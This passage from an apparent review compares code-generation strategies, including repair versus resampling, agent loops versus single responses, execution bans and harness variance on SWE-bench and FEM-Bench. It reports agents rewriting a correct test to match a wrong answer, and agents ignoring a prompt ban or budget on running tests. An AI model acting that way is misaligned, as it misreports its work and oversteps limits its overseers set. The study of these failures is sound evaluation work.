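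With the same stopping rule, resampling would have been roughly a third to a half cheaper for all four models. This estimate is approximate because the samples used a temperature of 0.8 and the repairs a temperature of zero, and first answers may succeed less often at the higher setting. But resampling would still be cheaper unless first samples failed more than twice as often as assumed.

Repair still solved about four more problems than resampling with Llama 3.3 70B and about six more with Llama 4 Scout. On an equal token budget, however, resampling could have drawn about eight more samples for each problem that the first five had failed to solve. The differences are also within the range of ordinary variation between runs. After two repairs with the same prompt, Llama 3.3 70B had solved 90.9% of the problems in one of Arimbur's runs and 87.8% in another.

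The same figures give a rough estimate of how many tokens a repair uses. If the first attempts in the repair run were as long as the independent samples, each repair used between 850 and 1,000 tokens, 3.2 to 3.5 times as many as a fresh sample. Across the seven models, the first repair fixed 34% of the failed HumanEval programs, the second 14% of the remainder, the third 12% and the fourth 4%. By the decision rule, a first repair with a 34% chance of success is worth its tokens only if a fresh sample would succeed less than about 11% of the time, and a fourth repair would almost never be worthwhile.

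### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define the budget. Olausson and colleagues count a repair as one sample, although it may use three times as many tokens. Arimbur counts tokens but applies different stopping rules. Kapoor and colleagues count dollars, which include the price of longer prompts. For the same set of programs, repair could therefore have a small advantage under one unit and a small disadvantage under another.

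The strength of the model also matters, but its effect is hard to predict because a better model is better both at repairing programs and at writing them correctly on a new attempt, so q and p rise together. On APPS, 10.8% of GPT-4's repairs passed, compared with 4.7% for GPT-3.5 and 1.1% for Code Llama, and GPT-4 benefited most from repair. Yet GPT-3.5 gained as much as 34% in relative terms on the hardest APPS problems, where fresh samples rarely succeed, and Code Llama gained up to 10% on HumanEval. In Arimbur's results, the smallest model was the only one that solved more problems with five samples than with repair.

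Better feedback raises q without changing p, so it is the clearest way to favor repair. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's mistakes, the share of successful repairs on APPS rose from 4.7% to 11.5%, slightly above GPT-4's rate on its own programs. In the side experiment with 40 failed programs, explanations by 16 human participants raised GPT-4's repair rate from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants' explanations. The tasks were mostly easy, and nobody recorded how long the participants took, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain justifies the cost of their time.

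Some errors come with better feedback than others. Arimbur found that models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined name appears in the error message, while a failed assertion may show only that the answer is wrong.

Feedback helps most when every new sample would repeat the same mistake. On 50 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at first and 16% after repairs. Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format. If a model misunderstands the format, sampling again from the same prompt is unlikely to help, but one error message may be enough to correct the mistake. A clearer prompt might also correct it, for both repair and resampling, so such gains can reflect missing information in the task description more than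 skill at debugging.

None of these experiments used the most capable current models, and most used short functions or contest problems. In a repository, an error trace may reveal something about the surrounding code that sampling more programs never would.

### Other ways to spend the same budget

Fresh samples can also come from a different model. One response from the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama takes about as many arithmetic operations as ten from the 7-billion version, and as much machine time as fourteen. Hassid and colleagues compared models on equal budgets and found that small models beat large ones as long as the benchmark's tests were used to choose among the samples. On HumanEval, the two smallest models reached 60% in a quarter of the time the larger ones needed.

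On the harder APPS problems, the 13-billion-parameter version matched or beat the largest at almost every budget, and reached a given score with a half to a quarter of the computation. The 7-billion version kept up only when budgets were small. Hassid and colleagues suggest that it could not produce enough correct answers, however many samples it generated. In terms of the decision rule, using less computation per sample cannot compensate for a p close to zero.

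Matched controls are rare for larger systems. *CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a system that writes entire Python repositories from a description. Several "architect" agents propose designs, another agent chooses one, "developer" agents write the files, and a testing agent sends failures back for repair. The paper compares this system with CodeS, a simpler pipeline that plans the repository in layers before filling in the code. All systems use the same 27-billion-parameter model and are scored by the average share of the original project's tests that pass.

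| System | Tests passed | Median machine time per attempt (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass generation | 33.34% | 0.8 |
| CodeS | 43.25% | 7.0 |
| CodeTeam | 48.24% | 30.0 |
| CodeS, scaled up | 46.06% | 29.8 |
| Single agent, scaled up | 45.80% | 29.8 |

CodeTeam's lead over CodeS shrank from 5.0 points to 2.2 when both had about the same machine time, so more than half of the original gap came from using more machine time. A single agent given that much time also outscored CodeS on its normal budget. The remaining lead may be real, but Wang and colleagues treat the matched results as descriptive and report no significance test for them. The score also gives partial credit, and no system in the main comparison produced a repository that passed all the tests in its 520 attempts.

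Repair clearly mattered in CodeTeam. On a subset of 24 tasks, switching off the testing agent and the repairs it triggered lowered the share of tests passed by 7.2 percentage points. But the saved computation was not spent on anything else, so the comparison does not show that repair was the best use of that computation.

*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) held the budget fixed while changing how a system searches for a program. The system solves contest problems by building a tree of drafts. At each step it can choose an algorithm, write code, write tests or patch a program. Monte Carlo tree search decides which draft to develop next, favoring those that have scored well or been explored little. With GPT-4o, this solved 41.3% of a set of APPS problems and 46.7% of CodeContests. A greedy version, which always took the action that looked best and never returned to an earlier draft,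 solved 34.7% and 36.4%. Being able to abandon a draft and return to an earlier one therefore added seven to ten percentage points, which fits the finding that starting many programs works better than repairing one many times.

The comparison with other systems is less informative because the table of results includes no repeated sampling. ARIADNE averaged 29.7% over four models and four benchmarks, against 17.7% for the best of three other agent systems. Wei and colleagues also report token use for different search settings on CodeContests with DeepSeek-V3.2. The setting they recommend solved 42.4% of the problems at 111 tokens per solved problem, compared with 40.0% at 118 for their default. Trees one level deeper used more tokens and solved slightly fewer problems. The table gives no unit, but a complete search could hardly fit in 111 tokens, so the figures are probably in thousands. If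 so, the recommended setting used about 47,000 tokens per problem, solved or not. That is enough for more than 20 single responses of 2,000 tokens each, and the natural control is to generate that many and use the visible tests to choose one.

### The limit set by imperfect selection

Such a control works only as well as the check that chooses the answer. Suppose a candidate is correct with probability p, and wrong but accepted by the check with probability f. Suppose also that the check never rejects a correct program. Each draw then ends in a correct acceptance, a wrong acceptance or a rejection. If the system keeps drawing until the check accepts something, the answer it submits is correct with probability

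p/(p + f).

The number of draws does not appear in this expression. More samples make it likelier that the system finds something to submit, but they don't make the submission more trustworthy. With k draws, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

[1 − (1 − p − f)^k] × p/(p + f).

If 5% of sampled programs are correct (p) and another 5% are wrong but pass the check (f), the chance of selecting a correct program is 33% with ten samples and 50% with a hundred. More samples would not raise it above 50%. With a perfect check, a hundred samples would give a 99% chance.

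This limit is a particular problem for sampling a cheap model many times. If a small model writes a correct program 10% of the time and a wrong program that is accepted another 10%, resampling can never raise its accuracy above 50%. A larger model that is correct 60% of the time beats it with one response. Kapoor and colleagues saw a mild form of this with escalation, which scored 4.6 points below a single GPT-4 response even though it could call GPT-4. This happened because some programs from the cheaper models passed the example tests, and so were not escalated, but failed the graded tests.

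Across a whole benchmark, extra samples can make the accepted answers less reliable on average. If a program passes only after 19 others have failed, the task is probably hard and a correct solution unlikely. With the Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution from the earlier example and an f of 2% on every task, a program accepted on the first draw is correct about 94% of the time, compared with about 43% for one accepted after 19 rejections. When wrong submissions waste a developer's time or do other harm, a system should therefore stop sampling at some point and submit nothing.

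Actual values of f can be large. Tian and Chen graded their systems on the original APPS tests and also on an extended set with over 100 more tests per problem. DeepSeek-Coder's single responses solved 18.00% of the problems by the original tests but only 8.33% by the extended ones. If the extra tests are right, more than half of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. A selector using those original tests would have chosen badly, although it would have had far more tests than the few examples in a typical problem statement. (MetaGPT's lead over one response also fell, from 19 problems to 7.)

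The testing agent in CodeTeam is a more extreme case. It wrote its own tests from the requirements and the chosen design, and it accepted 282 of 520 repositories, none of which passed the project's full test suite. With p at zero, every acceptance is wrong and more sampling cannot help. The agent's tests could still be used to rank candidates, since the accepted repositories passed 55.2% of the project's tests on average and the rejected ones 40.0%.

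Model-written tests can still improve selection when a system combines them with reliable ones. Specine ranks programs first by the share of the given tests they pass, and uses model-written tests only to break ties because those tests may be wrong. Its pass@1 was 12% higher (relative) than that of a version without the model-written tests, and 18% higher than that of a version without the given tests. Selection is even weaker when the programs can't be run. Hassid and colleagues found that, without test results, a model trained to judge programs ranked candidates no better than likelihood alone.

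Imperfect tests also affect repair, perhaps more than they affect sampling. A model repairing a program is given the failed test and can write code that handles that case without fixing the underlying mistake, which raises f. A model generating independent samples cannot do this because it never receives the test results. The experiments of Olausson and colleagues and of Arimbur do not show how large this effect is, because they graded the repairs with the same tests that guided them. Measuring the effect requires grading both procedures on tests that neither has used.

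## Experiments that keep the model and the tasks and change only the procedure

Three studies from 2026 each gave the same models the same tasks under different procedures and graded the results with hidden tests. One compared single responses with agents on self-contained scientific code, another forbade agents to run tests, and the third compared a short fixed pipeline with several agent loops.

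### Finite element code in one response and in two agents

The finite element method calculates how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving the equations for all of them together. *FEM-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model can write code for such calculations in a single response. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of its 33 introductory tasks at least once in five attempts and 26 every time, which left agents little room for improvement. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) therefore adds 17 harder tasks, on subjects such as metal that deforms permanently, thin plates and vibrating solids. Each of six models attempted every new task five times with a single response per attempt, and five times in each of two agents, for a total of 85 runs per model and procedure.

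The prompt contains the first line of a Python function and a long description of the physics, the numerical method and the data format. Some tasks come in several versions that supply all, some or none of the helper functions. The grader runs the finished function on inputs the model has not seen and compares its output with a reference program's. There is no repository to search, so an agent's advantage has to come mainly from running code, revising it or using more tokens.

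SimpleAgent, which Hamdi and colleagues wrote for the study, has only two actions, running Python in a fresh sandbox and submitting. It accepts a submission only if the latest program ran without an error. OpenHands can also edit files that persist between steps, use a command line, plan, and delegate work to other agents. Each run of either agent was limited to two million tokens (input and output combined), 200 steps and two hours.

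OpenHands had internet access, but SimpleAgent did not. OpenHands opened its browser in 30 of 510 runs, and some runs downloaded files from the public FEM-Bench repository, which held the tasks of the earlier study. Any difference between the two agents may therefore come from internet access as well as from their tools. The single responses also had the advantage of a higher length limit, at least 128,000 tokens compared with 30,000 for each agent call.

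Each cell below gives the result for one response, then SimpleAgent, then OpenHands, in percent.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 / 85.9 / 84.7 | 90.6 / 96.5 / 91.2 | 65.9 / 77.1 / 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 / 75.3 / 82.4 | 84.1 / 85.3 / 88.2 | 52.4 / 64.1 / 72.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 / 72.9 / 52.9 | 81.8 / 85.3 / 72.9 | 42.9 / 57.1 / 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 / 60.0 / 57.6 | 71.2 / 78.2 / 71.2 | 42.9 / 41.2 / 42.9 |
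| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 / 57.6 / 56.5 | 70.6 / 80.6 / 76.5 | 38.8 / 38.2 / 37.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 / 65.9 / 44.7 | 49.4 / 80.0 / 67.6 | 14.1 / 53.5 / 27.1 |

Across all six models, single responses succeeded in 301 of 510 runs, SimpleAgent in 355 and OpenHands in 322. More than half of SimpleAgent's extra successes came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model, which went from 28 successes to 56. For GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither agent changed pass@1 much, or pass^3, the chance that all three runs succeed.

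With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5's pass@3 rose from 90.6% to 96.5% and its pass^3 from 65.9% to 77.1%. Nearly all of the rise in pass@3 comes from one task, which asks for the shape functions of a triangular plate element. Opus 5 solved it in none of five single responses and in two of five SimpleAgent runs. This is weak evidence, because if the procedure made no difference, two successes in ten runs would both fall among SimpleAgent's five about 22% of the time. The rise in pass^3 comes mostly from tasks that Opus 5 could already solve sometimes. For example, it solved a task on a rubber-like material, with no helper functions supplied, in two of five single responses and in all five SimpleAgent runs.

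The other models similarly produce steadier results on tasks they could already solve. A table compares each agent with single responses across the 102 combinations of model and task.

| Change in successes out of five | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Newly solved (from none to at least one) | 10 | 9 |
| More successes than before | 31 | 22 |
| Unchanged | 49 | 53 |
| Fewer successes, but at least one | 11 | 13 |
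| Lost (from at least one to none) | 1 | 5 |

Some of these changes are chance, since a second set of five single responses would also differ from the first. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. SimpleAgent has 41 gains and 12 losses, which is hard to put down to luck. OpenHands has 31 and 18, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. (The same tasks recur for all six models, so the combinations are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest.)

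The token budget explains much of OpenHands' weaker result. OpenHands reached a token or time limit in 83 runs, compared with nine for SimpleAgent, and two more OpenHands runs ended without a submission. On one task, about materials that separate along an interface, Kimi K3 succeeded in all five single responses, but all five of its OpenHands runs used up their tokens before submitting anything. The budget counts the whole history again each time the model rereads it, so an agent whose history starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step would use up the budget after about 40 steps, long before the 200-step limit.

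Among the runs that ended in a graded submission, OpenHands succeeded in 76% and SimpleAgent in 71%, although these runs may have been on easier tasks. Other losses were not caused by the budget. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from five successes to none on a three-dimensional vibration task in OpenHands, although it submitted an answer every time.

### What the agents cost

For Claude Opus 5, the 85 runs cost $38.54 in SimpleAgent and $74.15 in OpenHands, or about $0.53 and $1.03 per successful run. SimpleAgent was cheaper for all six models. Hamdi and colleagues plot the cost of single responses on logarithmic charts without giving the amounts, so the extra cost of using an agent can't be calculated exactly. They note that single responses remain competitive on cost where pass^3 is high.

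The study did not test spending an agent's budget on more single responses. The average SimpleAgent run with Opus 5 cost $0.45, which would buy about 18,000 output tokens at the model's price. If a single response averaged 6,000 tokens, including reasoning, one agent run would cost about as much as three responses. At least one of three responses is correct 90.6% of the time, while a single SimpleAgent run is correct 85.9% of the time. The same comparison favors three responses for every model except DeepSeek V4 Flash.

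A person or a program would still have to pick the correct response. In a separate experiment, Hamdi and colleagues measured how well models write tests, counting a test as successful if it accepted the reference program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. 64.6% of Opus 5's tests succeeded. A system that used such tests to choose among three responses would often choose correctly, but nobody has measured how often, and without that number we can't tell whether the agent's loop was worth its cost here.

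### Why the agents' own tests passed

Of the agent runs that submitted an answer, 249 failed the grader, and in all 249 the agent had checked its work in some way. Hamdi and colleagues had three models read the records of these runs and label what was wrong with the checks, often with more than one label per run.

| Weakness | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
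| The tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that the whole method was right |
| The test contained the same error as the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the function and the expected results |
| The agent changed the test to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong answer |
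| The agent changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula that had passed, and the new one gave impossible values |
| The tolerance was too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

When an agent writes both the program and the test, it can build the same misunderstanding of the task into both, so the test passes even though the program is wrong. A single response can contain the same misunderstanding, but there is no passing test to make the program look correct. Fourteen of the 15 cases of untested changes came from SimpleAgent, which requires that the last program ran without error but does not check that the submitted function is the one that ran. A harness that made this check could remove that weakness.

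These percentages do not measure how many failures better tests would have prevented. Hamdi and colleagues labelled only failed submissions, and successful runs may have had equally patchy tests but happened to produce correct code. The labels also involve judgment. The three models agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the rest.

Hamdi and colleagues then assigned the testing to a second model. A coder writes the function, and a tester, which has access to the task description and a compiled version of the code but not its source, writes tests and decides when to submit. In one run, the coder's first version matched a known solution almost perfectly but failed seven of the tester's 15 tests. A correction reduced the failures to four. A new test, which shifted the whole object sideways, then helped the coder find an incorrect derivative, and the third version passed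 all 27 accumulated tests and the grader.

With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, pass@3 was 97.6% and pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest in the study. The 85 runs cost $65.72. In single responses, the two models' pass^3 was 68.8% and 79.4%. Neither model ran alone in SimpleAgent, so it is unclear how much of this gap came from the loop, the separate tester or the second model. Swapping the roles gave a pass@3 of 91.8% and a pass^3 of 84.7%. The pair did better with Fable as the tester, although Astra had written far better tests in the separate experiment (82.6% successful, against 49.9% for Fable). Skill at writing tests from a description may differ from skill at finding faults in a particular program, or five runs per task may be too few to rank the two arrangements.

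### Programs that agents compiled passed more often

The gains on FEM-Bench reflect the combined effects of running code, revising it and using extra tokens. One way to separate these effects might be to compare cases where an agent ran its code with cases where it did not. Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026) offer such a comparison in *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?*. They had five open-weight models use the agent OpenCode to write 175 small C++ programs for numerical problems, most of which had to divide their work among many processor cores. The agent compiled 108 of the programs at least once, and 90 of those gave correct results, compared with five of the 67 it never compiled.

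Bantel and colleagues conclude that the loop is "highly effective, but only if the model actually uses it". The figures cannot establish this, because the models that compiled their code were also the stronger ones. The two weakest models account for most of the 67 programs. One ended 29 of its 35 sessions without compiling anything, and the other usually stopped after reading one file, before it had written any code to compile.

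The problem remains when comparing sessions of a single model. Two of the three stronger models also ended a few sessions without writing code, and these sessions count as never compiled, so compiling is partly a sign that a session got far enough to have something to compile. The study also has no single-response condition. For that comparison, Bantel and colleagues cite earlier work by some of them, in which many programs generated from single prompts needed human fixes before they would compile, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Establishing that compiling helps would require running the same model on the same task with and without access to the compiler.

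### Agents that may not run the project

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied whether and how agents could run code while repairing bugs. In 7,745 published runs on SWE-bench, agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. The experiment then had three agents attempt the same 200 tasks under each of five rules about running code, for a total of 3,000 repair attempts. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open model. The tasks were the first 100 of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified.

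Under the strictest rule, the prompt prohibited the agent from running tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. The loosest rule let the agent run anything. The other rules either limited it to one or three test runs or asked it to keep the cost in mind.

| Agent | Tasks | Solved without running the project | Solved with free execution | Tokens saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
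| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% |

Free execution raised the share of tasks that Claude Code and Codex solved by an average of 1.25 percentage points. The ban on execution also cut Claude Code's running time by about half. Codex saved far less, and almost nothing on Verified. The token figures do not separate cached from new input, so using 62% fewer tokens does not necessarily cut the cost by 62%. Codex's reported output is almost exactly a quarter of its input under every rule and on both sets of tasks. This suggests that the split was calculated from a fixed ratio, so only the totals are informative.

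None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, but the tests could easily have missed a small benefit. For each row, Lin and colleagues tested only the tasks on which the two rules gave different results. On Lite, Claude Code had 11 such tasks, five solved only under the ban and six only with free execution. For a significant result, at least ten of the 11 would have had to be solved under the same rule, a gap of nine points. A real benefit of three or four points would usually have gone undetected.

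Showing that two conditions are equally good requires a different test, one of whether the data rule out a gap larger than some margin. With a margin of five points, only one of the six rows passed. Pooling the 400 pairs of runs from the two commercial agents gives a more precise estimate. In 21 pairs only the run with free execution solved the task, and in 16 only the run under the ban did. The 95% interval for the benefit of free execution therefore runs from about −1.7 to +4.2 points, if the pairs are treated as independent even though both agents attempted the same tasks. Running the project's code made no large difference for these agents on these tasks, but it may have made a small one.

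Claude Code did not fully comply with the ban. It attempted about 0.8 test runs per task and got a usable result from fewer than 0.4, compared with about five when execution was unrestricted. When Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified tasks with a ban that the tool itself enforced, Claude Code solved 63, four fewer than with unrestricted execution.

The budgets are less informative because only Codex roughly kept to them. Claude Code attempted six to eight test runs per task whether its budget was one or three. OpenCode did best with a budget of one test run, solving 14% of the Lite tasks and 17% of the Verified tasks, but it attempted 11 to 13 runs per task under this budget, about as many as with no limit. The limit can therefore hardly explain the better result, though Lin and colleagues suggest that it helped by keeping test output from filling the model's short context.

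Two observations help explain why running code changed so little. First, with execution banned, Claude Code made a single edit and no later changes in 66% of its runs, and Codex did so in 58%, so most runs had no revision that test results could have guided. Second, the agents' own tests usually passed even on tasks they failed both with and without execution. Among those tasks, where the agent had tested its code after an edit, at least one test run succeeded in 81% for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. As on FEM-Bench, the tests an agent ran were often not the ones that determined whether it had solved the task.

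The study does not compare an agent with a single response, because even under the ban the agents searched the repository, read files, chose what to edit and could revise their work over many calls. Codex used over 400,000 tokens per task while completing almost no test runs. Lin and colleagues write that the loop is valuable even if repeated execution within it may not be, but their experiment tests only the value of repeated execution.

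### A pipeline of four calls against loops of a hundred

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) changed the whole procedure rather than one part of it. They ran six harnesses with each of three open models on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same server, grader and token counter throughout. One harness was the Agentless pipeline, which they reduced to one candidate patch without test validation, leaving a median of four model calls. This version is the closest in the study to single-pass generation, although its first calls still search for the files to edit.

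The other five harnesses let the model choose at least some of its steps. AutoCodeRover does so only within fixed phases, and the remaining four are full loops.

Each cell below shows the number of tasks solved out of 100, the median number of calls per run, and the millions of tokens used per solved task, including tokens from failed runs.

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
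|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 61 (110; 26.3) | 51 (65; 6.9) | 44 (23; 6.9) |
| OpenHands | 63 (119; 15.6) | 42 (57; 5.1) | 54 (39; 4.3) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 (128; 9.5) | 49 (92; 6.2) | 22 (62; 9.9) |
| SWE-agent | 22 (169; 87.8) | 51 (147; 11.0) | 31 (25; 6.7) |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 (50; 4.8) | 28 (86; 1.2) | 27 (20; 1.1) |
| Agentless, one candidate | 39 (4; 0.1) | 23 (4; 0.2) | 17 (4; 0.2) |

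With the best harness for each model, a loop solved 24 to 37 more tasks than the pipeline, a gap too large to attribute to chance even with one run per task. But the loop's results depended on the harness, varying by 28 to 44 points for each model. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in SWE-agent, which is 17 fewer than the pipeline solved with four calls. SWE-agent was one of the two best harnesses for GLM-4.7-Flash. Devstral-Small, whose makers developed it with the maintainers of OpenHands, did best in OpenHands and solved fewer than half as many tasks in mini-SWE-agent.

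Much of the spread reflects whether a model can finish a run in a given harness. Zhao and colleagues sorted the 1,100 unsuccessful runs by cause. For Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent, 95% of the failures were runs that stalled, repeated useless actions or used up their budget, compared with 32% in OpenHands. A comparison of single-pass generation with an agent on this model could therefore strongly favor either one, depending on the harness.

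The harnesses also had different step and time limits, some of which Zhao and colleagues adjusted during the experiment because runs were taking too long. The limit on tokens written was the same for all runs. The results compare the six harnesses as configured and cannot show which features caused the differences.

### What one long run would buy

The pipeline was far cheaper. With Qwen3-Coder-Next it used about 0.1 million tokens per solved task, against 15.6 million for OpenHands. Multiplying by the number of solved tasks and dividing by the 100 attempts gives the average size of a run:

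OpenHands: 63 × 15.6 million / 100 ≈ 9.8 million tokens

Agentless: 39 × 0.1 million / 100 ≈ 39,000 tokens.

One OpenHands run would therefore cost as much as about 250 pipeline runs. The published 0.1 is rounded from a value between 0.05 and 0.15, so the true ratio is between about 170 and 500. The same calculation gives about 60 to 100 pipeline runs per OpenCode run with GLM-4.7-Flash, and 55 to 90 per OpenHands run with Devstral-Small.

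These counts include cached tokens at full price, which overstated an agent's cost about sevenfold in Kumar and Pandey's data. If the overstatement is the same here, and caching saved the pipeline little, one OpenHands run with Qwen3-Coder-Next would still cost as much as 24 to 70 pipeline runs. Stronger models may need much shorter loops. Zhao and colleagues estimate from published records that OpenHands with GPT-5 solved 70 of the same tasks using about 1.0 million tokens per solved task, or 0.7 million per run.

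Zhao and colleagues did not run the matched-budget test. The pipeline had one attempt per task, and its standard version, which writes several candidates and ranks them with tests, was not among the six tested. So the experiment does not show whether OpenHands solved 24 more tasks because of its loop or because it used 250 times as many tokens. Repeated pipeline runs would probably solve more than 39 tasks if a perfect judge chose among the patches. But the runs might keep searching the wrong file, and a real selection step would sometimes accept a wrong patch.

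Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 79 tasks in at least one of the six harnesses, 16 more than in the best one, but this count doesn't answer the question either. Zhao and colleagues point out that it pools six attempts per task, and that six attempts in one harness might have solved as many. The test also need not go as far as 250 runs. OpenHands would barely have started reading at 39,000 tokens, and a budget between the two would be fairer to both.

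### What the loop adds

| Change of procedure | Search | Running code | Revision | Tokens | Gain in solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEM-Bench: one response to SimpleAgent | Not needed | Added | Added | More, amount unpublished | 10.6 points on average |
| Bug repair: ban to free execution, commercial agents | Allowed in both | Added | Allowed in both | 1 to 2.7 times as many | 1.25 points on average |
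| Bug repair: Agentless to OpenHands | Preset steps to free choice | Added | Added | About 50 to 250 times as many | 19 to 37 points |

**Search** probably accounts for much of what an agent loop adds on repository tasks. When Lin and colleagues banned execution, most runs of the commercial agents consisted of searching, reading and one edit, and the agents solved nearly as many tasks as before. Such a run is close to a single response to a prompt that the model assembled itself. This fits the older result for Claude 3 Opus, which came close to SWE-agent's score once its prompt contained the right code. But search can't explain the whole gain, because SimpleAgent still gained about ten points on FEM-Bench, where there was nothing to search.

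Running code seems to matter more when a program is new and its errors are numerical. A model can often see from the source why a function crashes, but a wrong factor in a stress calculation may show only in the output. The two studies also used different models, though, and neither compared kinds of task within one experiment. A useful follow-up would ban execution on FEM-Bench but let the agent review and rewrite its function over several calls, to show what revision adds without execution. The bug-repair study could not show this because its agents could revise their work whether or not they could run code.

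The experiments leave **more computation** most open as an explanation for the gains. Using more tokens is not enough by itself, since Qwen3-Coder-Next used about 19 million per task in SWE-agent and solved fewer tasks than it did with 39,000 in the pipeline. But one harness using tokens badly is little evidence about what another procedure could achieve by using them well. Neither FEM-Bench nor *Pairing Matters* gave the procedure that used less computation as much as the agent had and a way to choose among its answers, so any method that is allowed to try again could produce part of each gain.

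## Differences between agent harnesses and between repeated runs

An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness, as the 44-point spread between harnesses in *Pairing Matters* showed. Smaller gaps could also be due to chance, because the same model in the same harness solves a somewhat different set of tasks each time it runs. With only one run of each system, a reader can't tell that variation from a real difference.

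### How far a score moves when nothing changes

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each combination of three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Results still varied at temperature zero, which should make the output repeatable. Servers group requests into changing batches and split the arithmetic across processors, and the resulting rounding differences sometimes change a token.

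One changed token can greatly affect an agent's run because each step depends on the previous ones. In two temperature-zero runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from Django, a web framework, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and later broke the syntax by inserting the new method in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

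Results on individual tasks change more than the total does. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and scored between 17.3% and 18.7% each time, but 32.7% of the tasks were solved in at least one run. Most gains and losses cancel. The flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs, gives the size of what remains. If two runs of the same system differ on a share f of n tasks, and the tasks vary independently, chance gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of

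√(f/n).

With a flip rate of 13%, two equally good harnesses would typically differ by 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. Large studies have the same problem if they compare harnesses one model at a time. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers 20,454 combinations of task, model and harness but runs each only once. On its 274 general tasks, the typical difference would be about 2 points with any one model at the same flip rate.

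### Three harnesses measured against a rerun

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, judged the differences between harnesses against the differences between repeated runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Claude Code and OpenCode give the model tools for reading and editing files, send a long system prompt and shorten the history when it grows too large. mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line and never shortens the history. All the agents worked offline, because many had fetched the published fix in earlier runs.

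All seven models attempted the hard tasks, which are the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take a developer more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted another 447 tasks from the benchmark, of which about 445 could be scored. These are the numbers of hard tasks solved in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
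| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses were 0.4 to 1.5 points apart, which is indistinguishable from zero. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

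Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks at the median. Repeating a run unchanged also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%. The harnesses also did not seem to specialise in particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved a task in each of the two runs. The same harness solved it both times in five of these cases, and a different harness solved it each time in the other seven.

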